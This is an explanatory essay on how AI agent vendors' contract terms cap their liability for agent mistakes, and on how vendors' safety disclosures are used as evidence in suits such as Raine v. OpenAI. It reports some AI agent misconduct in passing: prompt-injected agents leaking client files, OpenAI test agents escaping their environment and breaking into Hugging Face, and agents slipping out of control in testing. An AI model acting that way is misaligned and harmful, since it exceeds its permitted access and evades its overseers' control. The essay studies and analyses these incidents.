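The same sentence can warn users of a danger and, as a contract term, determine who pays for the resulting loss. "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended" would be an ordinary warning on a support page. In Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the version for US users, it follows the words "you acknowledge and agree", so Anthropic can cite it against a user who complains that the agent did something unintended. The accountant may well face that argument, because the most likely remaining claim for the $18,000 is breach of contract.

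Terms can also turn a vendor's advice into an obligation. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to comply with any "documentation, guidelines, or policies" that OpenAI makes available, and Anthropic has a similar clause about posted guidelines. Anthropic could therefore argue that the accountant broke the contract by connecting client mail against the advice on its support page. That argument seems weak, since the page only advises against such use.

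### "As is" supply and disclaimed warranties

Both companies supply their services "as is", which means the customer accepts them in whatever condition they are in. A warranty disclaimer usually follows, removing promises that the law would otherwise add to a sale, such as that the product is fit for ordinary use. Anthropic also disclaims any warranty of security or privacy, the two qualities the accountant's agent most obviously lacked.

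A claim for breach of contract requires a broken promise, and under these clauses the vendor makes the accountant very few promises. An advertisement stating that the agent keeps client files private might count as one. US sales law makes such a specific promise hard to disclaim, but that law covers goods and may not extend to a software subscription.

### Responsibility for the agent's actions

The next clause makes users responsible for what the agent does. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) states that from 9 October users are responsible for their use of the social network, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". Anthropic's US terms make users responsible for "all Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems.

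SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, contain the fullest version of a clause that moves losses to users. They cover the Grok assistant except when people use it inside X. SpaceXSI lists sending communications, modifying files and dealing with financial institutions among Grok's possible "Agentic Actions". It disclaims responsibility for all such actions and makes users responsible for "any consequences, costs, or liabilities arising therefrom".

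OpenAI's Terms of Use, still worded for a chatbot, make users responsible for inputs, outputs and activity under their accounts, and do not mention an agent's actions. OpenAI seems to have put its agent clause elsewhere. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, a change of 30 September 2026 requires users of OpenAI's always-on dots to set appropriate limits and monitor them, and makes users liable for the transactions dots carry out for them.

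The terms of X, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all refer to actions on the user's behalf, so the accountant can argue, as with Anthropic's support page, that the agent was acting for the fraudster. One sentence in SpaceXSI's terms supports this argument further, because it says users accept liability for the actions "you direct". The argument might succeed, since courts often read unclear wording in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. But it would only free the accountant from responsibility under this clause and would not make the vendor pay, because the clauses that limit the vendor's liability cover anything related to the service.

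### Excluded losses and the cap

Those limits come in two layers, the first of which excludes whole categories of loss. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential damages, which roughly means losses that come from the customer's own circumstances and not from the failure itself. A vendor would probably put the accountant's repayment to the client in that category. *Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's guide for companies that buy agents, warns that many of the losses a defective agent is likely to cause count as indirect or consequential. Anthropic's US consumer terms exclude direct damages as well.

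The second layer is the liability cap, which limits whatever liability remains after the first. ConductAtlas, quoting a copy of X's terms made before the October update, gives the cap as the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the past six months for the service concerned. Its record of the October version still refers to a cap of $100 or the amount paid. The figure for Google comes from Loyal Agents, a project that compared four companies' consumer terms in April 2026.

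The table assumes that the accountant has paid $40 a month for two years.

| Vendor | Cap: the greater of | Maximum recovery | Share of $18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $100 or six months' fees | $240 | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | $100 or six months' fees | $240 | 1.3% |
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' fees | $480 | 2.7% |
| Google | $200 or 12 months' fees | $480 | 2.7% |
| SpaceXSI | $100 or all fees paid | $960 | 5.3% |

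Under a cap like X's, the accountant bears at least $17,760 of the loss. The differences between vendors would hardly influence anyone's choice of agent. The caps also set only the most a vendor would pay, and the accountant would receive nothing if a court treated the whole repayment as an excluded loss.

### Indemnities and limits on suing

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Anthropic's US consumer terms require users to indemnify the company for claims and legal fees arising from their use of the service or the service's actions, and SpaceXSI's terms are similar. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations, although an accountant who works alone might count as a business.

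Suppose the client sued Anthropic directly, and Anthropic spent $30,000 on lawyers before paying the client $18,000. The clause's wording would let Anthropic demand $48,000 from the accountant. The cap protects only the vendor, so nothing limits what the accountant might owe. Vendors may rarely enforce such clauses against individuals, since suing a customer who has just lost money to a fraudster would be bad publicity.

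The last group of clauses governs where and how a user can sue. Anthropic requires US consumers to use the courts in San Francisco and does not require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. OpenAI requires arbitration, except for claims in small-claims court, but users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. SpaceXSI sends disputes to courts in two Texas counties and sets a deadline of one year for federal claims and two years and a day for state claims, where the law permits. X also sends disputes to Texas courts. OpenAI, SpaceXSI and X all have users waive jury trials and class actions.

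These clauses matter more because the cap is so low. Few people would hire a lawyer in Texas to recover $240. If one malicious web page had led the same agent to leak files from 10,000 subscribers, their capped claims would total $2.4 million, enough to justify a class action, but the waiver stops them from combining those claims.

### What business customers get

Business contracts are somewhat more generous. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern its API and the other products that refer to them. According to ConductAtlas's summary, these terms cap liability at 12 months' fees and exclude lost profits and lost data. If a six-person accounting firm paid $40 a month for each person, the cap would be $2,880, or 16% of the client's $18,000 loss. A customer that spent $60,000 a year could in principle recover the full loss, again provided it counted as direct.

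The more notable difference is that the vendor also gives an indemnity. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* quotes an announcement in which Anthropic promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of its services, and to pay approved settlements and judgments. The promise took effect for API customers in January 2024. ConductAtlas notes that the cap does not apply to it.

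OpenAI also indemnifies business customers against intellectual-property claims, with six exceptions by ConductAtlas's count. One concerns combining OpenAI's service with other companies' products. Agents are useful largely because they connect to such products, so a deployer would want to know how broadly that exception applies.

Clifford Chance finds that standard indemnities do not usually cover an agent's actions, and that customers have no clear way to recover the cost of claims by people the agent harms. The firm thinks large customers can negotiate better terms for expensive or custom-built agents, but buyers of off-the-shelf products may not be able to. It expects vendors to offer more protection as adoption grows, as happened with earlier cloud software.

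Vendors probably find copyright claims easier to cover because they chose the training data and can estimate the cost of a lawsuit. They know much less about which mailbox a customer will connect to an agent. But the copyright indemnity shows that vendors will accept an uncapped risk when enough large customers ask them to.

### How common these clauses are

The most careful comparison is *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), which examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood on 6 November 2025, from the position of a consumer in the EU. Two people separately annotated each service's terms using a list of 59 questions. In 57 cases only one of the pair had recorded an answer, and in 29 their answers differed. The annotators settled each of these cases with a colleague experienced in legal texts.

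All six services disclaimed warranties and made users liable for both inputs and outputs, but none explained how to meet that responsibility. Finding the contract also took work. ChatGPT's terms comprise seven documents and Copilot's five, according to AIAL's project website, *Terms of (Ab)Use*.

Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot reasonably be held responsible for outputs when the company builds the model, writes its hidden instructions and runs the filters. This criticism applies only partly to agents. The accountant had no more control over the model than a chatbot user has, but chose which mailbox to connect and what the agent could do there. The study also predates the newest agent clauses and did not cover advertising, which may create expectations that the terms then disclaim.

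The study found that Mistral's terms for Le Chat prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. The terms did not make clear whether this applied to ordinary consumers.

For the United States, Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* summarises a working paper by the law professors John Newman and Andres Sawicki, who reviewed 100 generative AI contracts. Users promise to pay if their use leads to a copyright claim against the provider in 69.8% of them. A share of 100 contracts would be a whole percentage, so this figure must have a different base, which the summary does not state. The provider can change the terms without the user's consent in 96%, and 42% do not require it to give meaningful notice.

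Newman and Sawicki mainly study copyright, so their figures are only indirect evidence about agents. The figures do show that a user who dislikes one provider's terms is unlikely to find much better ones elsewhere. Loyal Agents reports a similar result for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the four providers accepted a duty of loyalty or care towards consumers, and paying for a subscription made no material difference.

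### The vendors' case for low caps

A vendor sells the same $40 subscription to someone who uses the agent to sort recipes and someone who uses it to handle merger documents. It cannot know in advance which customer could lose $5 million. If it covered every loss, the first customer would help pay to insure the second. Users also decide what the agent can access, and might be less careful if the vendor paid for every mistake. Anthropic states in its US terms that it would not offer the service without these limits on its liability. Clifford Chance notes that there is often a trade-off between a solution's price and a fair split of liability.

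These are good reasons for having some cap, but weaker ones for setting it at six months' fees. A cap of $20,000 would protect the vendor from the merger case and still cover the accountant. Its cost would depend on how often such losses happen. If one subscriber in 1,000 lost $18,000 each year, full compensation would average $18 per subscriber, or $1.50 a month. If one in 100 did, it would average $15 a month, and many people would reasonably prefer the cheaper product without cover. Vendors haven't published figures that would show which rate is more accurate.

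Credit cards are an imperfect but useful precedent. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, so the bank bears most of the fraud losses, yet banks still offer cards to almost everyone. A card issuer can refuse a suspicious payment and can sometimes reverse one that has gone through. An agent vendor can also block suspicious actions, but it can't retrieve a tax file from a fraudster.

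### Whether US courts would enforce the cap

The vendor must first show that the accountant agreed to the terms. An accountant can be bound by terms without having read them, but courts require a fair opportunity to notice them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states refused to enforce terms that a website had announced in tiny grey type. An accountant who signed up by pressing a button beside a clear link to the terms would almost certainly be bound.

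Later changes are easier to challenge. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the same court held that a telephone customer had no duty to keep checking the company's website for new terms. Under its terms, SpaceXSI updates the date at the top of the page when it makes a material change and treats continued use as acceptance. A change made this way might not bind a subscriber who received no other notice. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that seriously disadvantage users, which makes its updates much harder to challenge.

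The accountant could then argue that the cap is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. California courts look for unfairness in how the contract was made and in its terms, and more of one can make up for less of the other. A standard contract that nobody can negotiate is somewhat unfair in how it was made. Unfair terms are harder to show, because caps are common and courts have accepted them in online contracts. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), a California appeals court applied YouTube's limit on liability against a user whose videos the company had removed. The accountant paid for the agent and lost much more, but a US court would still probably enforce the cap against a contract claim for purely financial loss. Anthropic has expressed some doubt to investors that its caps will hold.

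Whether a class-action waiver is enforceable depends on whether the contract sends disputes to arbitration or to court. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that federal arbitration law overrides state rules against class waivers in arbitration clauses. That ruling protects OpenAI's waiver but not X's, which covers class actions in court and is enforceable only if state law allows it.

Liability caps are weakest when an agent injures someone. Under section 18 of the Restatement on product liability, a seller's disclaimers and limits do not reduce a valid claim for harm to a person from a new product. If a hidden instruction caused an agent to switch off the heating in January and an elderly resident developed hypothermia, the $240 limit would probably not apply, provided the court treated the agent as a product.

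Gross negligence is the other main exception. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a parent's signed release could not protect a city from a claim that gross negligence had caused a child's death at its summer camp. SpaceXSI's terms exempt gross negligence and wilful misconduct from the cap, so a Grok user could rely on the contract itself. But gross negligence in California means an extreme departure from ordinary care. A vendor that tests its agent against prompt injection and adds safeguards will usually not be grossly negligent, even if the safeguards fail.

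### Unfair-terms law in Europe and the UK

EU law gives consumers more protection. Under the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists suspect terms, including limits on liability for death or injury and inappropriate limits on a consumer's rights when a service performs badly. Pandit and colleagues argue that the disclaimers they found match the second type and are potentially unfair, though a court would have to decide each case.

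An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The EU's Court of Justice has held that national judges generally may not rewrite an unfair term to make it fair. If a judge found a €100 cap unfair, the vendor would lose the cap entirely and could not ask the judge to raise it to €20,000 instead. Vendors with European customers therefore have some reason not to set their caps too low.

The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) protects users more than the American one. Anthropic does not limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, acknowledges consumers' legal rights to a service of satisfactory quality, and drops the general requirement that users indemnify it. It still caps its liability for most other losses at six months' fees or €100. In its European terms, SpaceXSI accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the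 user signed up. A leak through prompt injection would seem to qualify, since vendors publish warnings about it.

The directive doesn't protect the accountant, because it covers only people acting outside their trade or profession. Anthropic's European consumer terms also prohibit business use. An accountant in Dublin who sorted client mail with a personal subscription would have broken the contract and could not claim consumer protection against its terms.

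UK law also protects consumers against unfair terms, and the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 gives some protection to businesses, such as the accountant's, that buy on a supplier's standard terms. If English law governs the contract, a supplier can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can limit liability for most other losses only as far as is reasonable. When judging what is reasonable, courts consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the supplier could have insured itself.

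Whether courts enforce a cap on a software supplier's liability depends on the circumstances. St Albans council lost about £1.3 million in local tax after a program overstated the local population, and its supplier, ICL, tried to limit its liability to £100,000 under their contract. The courts rejected that cap in the 1990s, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the price of the software because two experienced companies had negotiated as equals. An accountant who clicked through a large vendor's terms seems closer to the council's position. The vendor would argue that $40 a month buys much less protection than a council's software contract.

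### What a deployer owes its own customers

A vendor's terms bind the deployer that accepts them, but the deployer's customers have usually agreed to nothing with the vendor. They can still claim against the deployer, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known example. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the site, which stated that Air Canada did not give this reduction after travel. Moffatt applied after his flight, and Air Canada refused him the reduction.

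Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct information elsewhere on the site did not excuse the airline, because Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

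The decision does not bind other courts and concerned wrong information, not an unauthorised action, but its reasoning applies well to agents. If an accounting firm used an agent to answer clients and the agent sent one client's tax file to a stranger, the firm could hardly blame the agent or cite a vendor's support page the client had never seen.

It is less clear whether the firm could protect itself with its own disclaimer. Air Canada also tried to rely on its tariff, the airline's contract with passengers, but it did not give the tribunal the relevant part, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-written clause would have worked. A firm could use its engagement letter to ask clients to accept the risk of the agent's mistakes. Some clients would sign without reading it, but others would ask why the firm was using the agent on their tax files at all. The firm would then have to weigh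 losing those clients against a possible $18,000 claim, of which its vendor might repay $2,880.

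## How a disclosure becomes evidence against the vendor

Contract terms can limit what a vendor owes its customers, but they do not stop anyone from using the vendor's own publications against it in court. US evidence rules generally allow a party's statements as evidence against it, even when the hearsay rule would exclude the same words from someone else. Support pages, system cards and a chief executive's public remarks usually qualify.

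The accountant's lawyer would start with the support page, because an archived copy that describes the attack can establish that the vendor knew about it before the client lost $18,000. A comparison in a system card, such as Anthropic's of Opus 5 in a browser with and without the auto mode safeguard, may be more damaging. If a vendor published a comparison like that and then sold the agent with the safeguard off, it would have documented a safer design that it chose not to use.

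### Which claims it helps

A disclosure helps a negligence claim a lot, because the plaintiff must show that the vendor took too little care against a foreseeable harm. A design-defect claim usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed, so VandeHei and Allen (2026) oversimplify when they write in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for Axios, that product liability depends on two words, "foreseeable" and "knew". Test results with and without a safeguard are stronger evidence for a design-defect claim than any number of general warnings.

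A vendor's knowledge of a risk matters most for punitive damages. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also tie that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent, so a chief executive's remarks are more useful evidence than an unsigned support page. A vendor that publishes its attack success rate while working to reduce it can credibly argue that it knew about the risk but did not disregard it.

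In a deceptive-marketing case, a warning normally helps the vendor because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a risk it described. But the warning hurts the vendor if it has also said something reassuring. An advertisement promising that an agent keeps files private may look merely careless by itself, but it looks dishonest beside a support page explaining how strangers can get the files out. The accountant would still gain little from this claim in California. Private plaintiffs under the state's Unfair Competition Law can win an injunction or restitution, and restitution here would cover some subscription fees but not the $18,000. The state can also seek civil penalties.

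A disclosure does not prove that the product was defective or that a defect caused the loss. Every carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash, even if none is defective. A statement that safeguards "do not eliminate every risk" concerns a general hazard, and the vendor can reply that no available design would remove it. A forecast about human extinction is even less relevant to an email agent, and a judge might exclude it as more inflammatory than informative. The vendor must also have known of the risk before the harm occurred.

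### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known complaint that relies on a vendor's safety documents has a difficulty with timing. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. The case concerns a chatbot, but lawyers could use an agent vendor's documents in the same way. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* has seven counts, including strict liability and negligence claims for both design defect and failure to warn.

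The family's lawyers at Edelson PC quote the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025, because it includes scores for GPT-4o, the older model Adam used. When testers sent one prompt at a time, GPT-4o scored 100% in a category covering self-harm instructions. In conversations of several turns, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT, it scored 73.5%. The lawyers argue that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on the easier test and so "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

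The lawyers also quote a post that OpenAI published on the day they sued. In it, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade". The lawyers present the post as an admission that OpenAI knew of the flaw, hid it and kept the product on sale.

Adam died on 11 April, months before either publication, so both are direct evidence only of what OpenAI knew in August. The post's phrase "We have learned over time" implies earlier knowledge, but not how much earlier, and the lawyers leave open whether OpenAI found the problem before launch or in the following months. OpenAI also published the 73.5% figure nineteen days before the family sued, which complicates the accusation of concealment. The lawyers could make the comparison only because OpenAI had run the harder test on its old model and published the result.

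Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use safety improvements a vendor made after an injury as proof of negligence, since companies might otherwise delay improvements. But this rule often does not cover a company's analysis of what went wrong, and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) California's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict-liability claims.

OpenAI's older documents are stronger evidence of what it knew and chose. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, including those about self-harm. In May 2024 it replaced them with the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and told ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" on mental health topics. In February 2025 it moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI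 had a safeguard and removed it twice. According to a *News Alert* (2025) about the amended complaint, this argument changed their theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct", which would make punitive damages easier to justify.

OpenAI could use the same documents in its defense. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than the lawyers' reading of it as a ban on any discussion. The later versions instructed ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm and to offer crisis resources. Refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager could also do harm. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that the instructions to keep talking but not enable self-harm were contradictory.

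Another allegation about an unused safeguard relies on logs. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with over 90% confidence, and that OpenAI failed to use the system to intervene. In the accountant's case, the equivalent would be a classifier that flagged the malicious email and an agent that sent the tax file anyway.

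Courts have not settled how much weight to give a vendor's safety publications. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* cites the earlier Character.AI case, *Garcia*, in which the judge let most claims proceed. But neither her ruling nor the order coordinating the suits against OpenAI decided what a plaintiff may prove with a system card.

### The suits of 2026

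Later complaints draw on similar material. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this when explaining why it had withdrawn an update, and safety researchers ask companies to publish this kind of candid account.

Lawyers can use the same sentence to support different claims. After OpenAI safety researchers warned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) says that Altman "agreed" with the researchers in this reply, which supports a claim that OpenAI knew about the problem. The Lines complaint calls the reply one of his "hollow assurances", which supports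 a claim that OpenAI made a promise and broke it.

State attorneys general mostly quote OpenAI to show deception. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) responds to a statement on OpenAI's page for parents with only the words "Not so". Eight more states sued on 14 October. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, including that its product is "trustworthy and reliable". These states coordinated, share the same lawyers and filed long identical passages, so the eight suits are not independent judgements.

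Those states also point to the danger of agents acting against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's admissions about an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents reached the internet from a test environment and broke into the platform. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The Hugging Face case also shows how public statements can lead investigators to private documents. In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (4 August 2026), attorneys general wrote that "facts already in the public record" suggested OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They asked it to preserve all materials about the intrusion. Once a case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, such materials can matter more than anything the company published.

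California sued OpenAI in November, adding a public nuisance claim, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the claim that it foresaw the danger. He also quotes OpenAI's assurances that it tested models under close monitoring in secure environments, which support the claim that it misled people about its precautions.

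### "May be used against us in litigation"

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

Seventeen days later, on 12 November, four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites an amended version of the prospectus from two days earlier, which states that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. It also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". The nonprofits agree with these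 warnings and want a court to order the companies to change their conduct.

Amodei could have kept quiet, but securities law left Anthropic little choice about including the risk factor. Anthropic also foresees consequences of candour beyond lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company warns in its prospectus that its safety positions may bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

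VandeHei and Allen conclude that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", though they also say defence lawyers will argue that the companies spoke often about dangers and took pains to reduce them. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. If so, a vendor that stayed silent would gain little defence and lose the benefit of having warned people.

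### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have an argument, called unravelling, that vendors should publish even unflattering results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981. Suppose ten vendors sell similar agents, with attack success rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Buyers know these rates but not which vendor has which. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5%, for every vendor, so those at 5% or below gain by publishing. The remaining five then average 8%, so the vendors at 6% and 7% gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst vendor is silent, and buyers can work out its rate from its silence.

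The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents, so the unravelling that the argument predicts has not happened among agent vendors. The argument assumes that buyers notice silence and think the worst of it, and many do not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, found that people were not suspicious enough when others withheld information, so those with bad news did better by withholding it. Most users of an agent never open its system card and would not notice if it were missing.

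The argument also depends on every vendor knowing its own rate, but testing is expensive and some vendors may not have done it. Suppose there are twenty vendors, two at each rate, and only one of each pair has run a test. Vendors that have measured 7% or more can stay silent and pass for untested. Even perfectly logical buyers will estimate that silent vendors average about 6.4%, so a vendor that has measured 10% benefits from staying silent.

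In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, vendors can stay silent but cannot mislead, because buyers can verify whatever they publish. An attack success rate is much weaker evidence because it depends heavily on the test, as the two browser tests of Opus 4.5 showed. A vendor with a poor agent can publish an accurate figure from an easy test, and buyers will struggle to distinguish it from a good figure on a hard test.

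Litigation makes the remaining assumption false, that publishing can hurt a vendor only through its reputation. If the legal risk of publishing any rate hurt each of the original ten vendors as much as looking two percentage points worse, the process would stop halfway, because the five vendors at 6% or above would gain nothing by publishing. In practice the legal risk probably rises with the rate, since a worse figure is stronger evidence against the vendor. The vendors whose users most need a warning would then have the most reason not to publish one.

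Keeping a bad test result private may prevent some lawsuits, because people who don't know about a flaw are less likely to sue over it. But the result stays in the vendor's files, where a plaintiff can find it in discovery. A vendor can more reliably avoid having a bad result on file by not running the test.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Mandatory disclosure would stop vendors from withholding what they know, but it could make them less willing to test. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell model this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Suppose a test costs $200,000 and is equally likely to go well or badly. A published good result brings in $1 million, and a published bad one loses $1 million. If disclosure is voluntary, the vendor publishes only good results, so testing earns it $300,000 on average. If it must publish either way, the expected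 gains and losses cancel out, and it loses the $200,000 cost of the test on average. A vendor that cares only about money will then not test, and nobody will learn what the test would have shown.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers choose better for any given amount of testing when companies must publish the results, but this duty can discourage testing. Whether disclosure should be mandatory therefore depends on how much testing the duty discourages. The same is true when companies are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, mandatory and voluntary disclosure work equally well in the model, because a company can't escape the cost of a risk by hiding it. US courts mostly apply something close to negligence to designs and warnings, and liability caps further reduce what vendors pay, so agent vendors are closer to the negligence case, where the choice of disclosure rule matters.

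The model leaves out some of the reasons vendors have to test. Anthropic could not have improved its browser safeguards without finding out which attacks worked. Skipping tests is also legally risky, because courts expect a manufacturer to know its product as an expert would and to test it accordingly. Plaintiffs already use this argument against OpenAI in the Lines and Carrier complaints, alleging that the company compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. A duty to disclose is therefore more likely to discourage optional tests, such as those against stronger attackers than anyone requires, than to end testing altogether.

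### Has litigation made vendors more guarded?

There is little evidence that legal exposure has made AI disclosures vaguer or rarer. VandeHei and Allen only predict that company lawyers will "push hard to tone down the candor". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the prospectus plays down the danger of AI "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. Legal exposure might be the reason, but a company selling shares also has a commercial motive to sound normal. Microsoft softened its advice about Windows agents without giving a reason, and better consent controls could explain the change.

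Bonta's complaint has the most direct example of guardedness. He writes that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is an opponent's account of what OpenAI told investigators, so it does not establish that OpenAI publishes less than it otherwise would.

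Some evidence suggests that lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. OpenAI published its post about safeguards degrading on the day the Raines sued, so publicity about the lawsuit may have prompted it. Anthropic's figures for its browser agent became more detailed between 2025 and 2026, while suits against AI companies multiplied. A better test would count the specific, checkable results that vendors with different legal exposure published before and after a major suit, though it would miss any tests that vendors skipped on a lawyer's advice.

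### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to stop plaintiffs from using good-faith safety reports as evidence. Congress did something similar for the road hazard surveys that states had to conduct to receive federal money. States feared that injured drivers would use the surveys to sue them, and a federal statute now keeps the surveys out of evidence and discovery. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the statute but read it narrowly, so plaintiffs can still obtain accident reports from an agency that collected them for other purposes.

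A comparable rule could bar plaintiffs from using a system card to prove negligence, while leaving logs, internal messages and the underlying test data open to discovery. The Raines would lose the easy comparison between 100% and 73.5%, but keep the 377 flagged messages. The rule would have to exclude advertising and false statements, or vendors would put both in their system cards to shield them. It would also make some injured people's cases harder to prove in exchange for better information for everyone else. That seems worthwhile only if vendors would publish more, and there is reason to doubt they would, since the evidence that litigation has silenced them is thin. Changing the rules of evidence also wouldn't stop a vendor that discloses risks from looking worse than a competitor that doesn't.

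Confidential reporting avoids the publicity. In US aviation, pilots report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. In California, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta put the number in a public complaint. He was doing his job, but other companies will probably be more careful about what they tell a prosecutor. Confidential reporting would work better if the reports went to a body with no power to sue.

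Users would learn nothing from confidential reports unless that body published something. It could combine vendors' figures on how often agents meet hostile content, one of the numbers the accountant lacked, without revealing which vendor had the worst record. The combined figures would not show the accountant which agent to avoid.

The third proposal is to punish concealment, so that a vendor loses more by hiding a risk than by disclosing it. US product-safety law already works partly this way. Companies face penalties if they don't promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, but they can report without admitting that a defect exists. For agents, a court might refuse to enforce a liability cap when the vendor knew about a specific flaw and hid it. The accountant could then recover more than $240, if the claim itself succeeded.

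A vendor can avoid penalties for concealment by never testing, which is the weakness that Polinsky and Shavell identified. Lawmakers would therefore need to require some testing too. They would also have to decide what counts as concealment, since a vendor's red-teamers may find hundreds of working attacks, and publishing them immediately would help criminals. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and vendors could have a similar period to block an attack before they had to disclose it. This would work poorly for prompt injection, because a vendor can block a particular attack by the deadline and still have no fix for the underlying weakness.

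## What risk factors in securities filings do for investors and companies

A vendor can lose a lot of money by hiding a risk from investors, even if it never faces consequences for hiding the same risk from users. US securities law also gives companies some protection if they properly warned investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it has now described the risks of the same agents to both users and investors.

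### What Item 105 requires

Before a company can sell shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which goes to buyers. An SEC rulebook called Regulation S-K lists what the prospectus must contain, and its Item 105 covers risk factors. The company must discuss the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky", give each one a descriptive heading, and explain concisely how it affects the company or the shares. Item 105 discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and any that are included go at the end under "General Risk Factors". If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of up to two pages near the front. Once a company is public, it publishes risk factors every year and, unless it is small, reports material changes to them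 every quarter.

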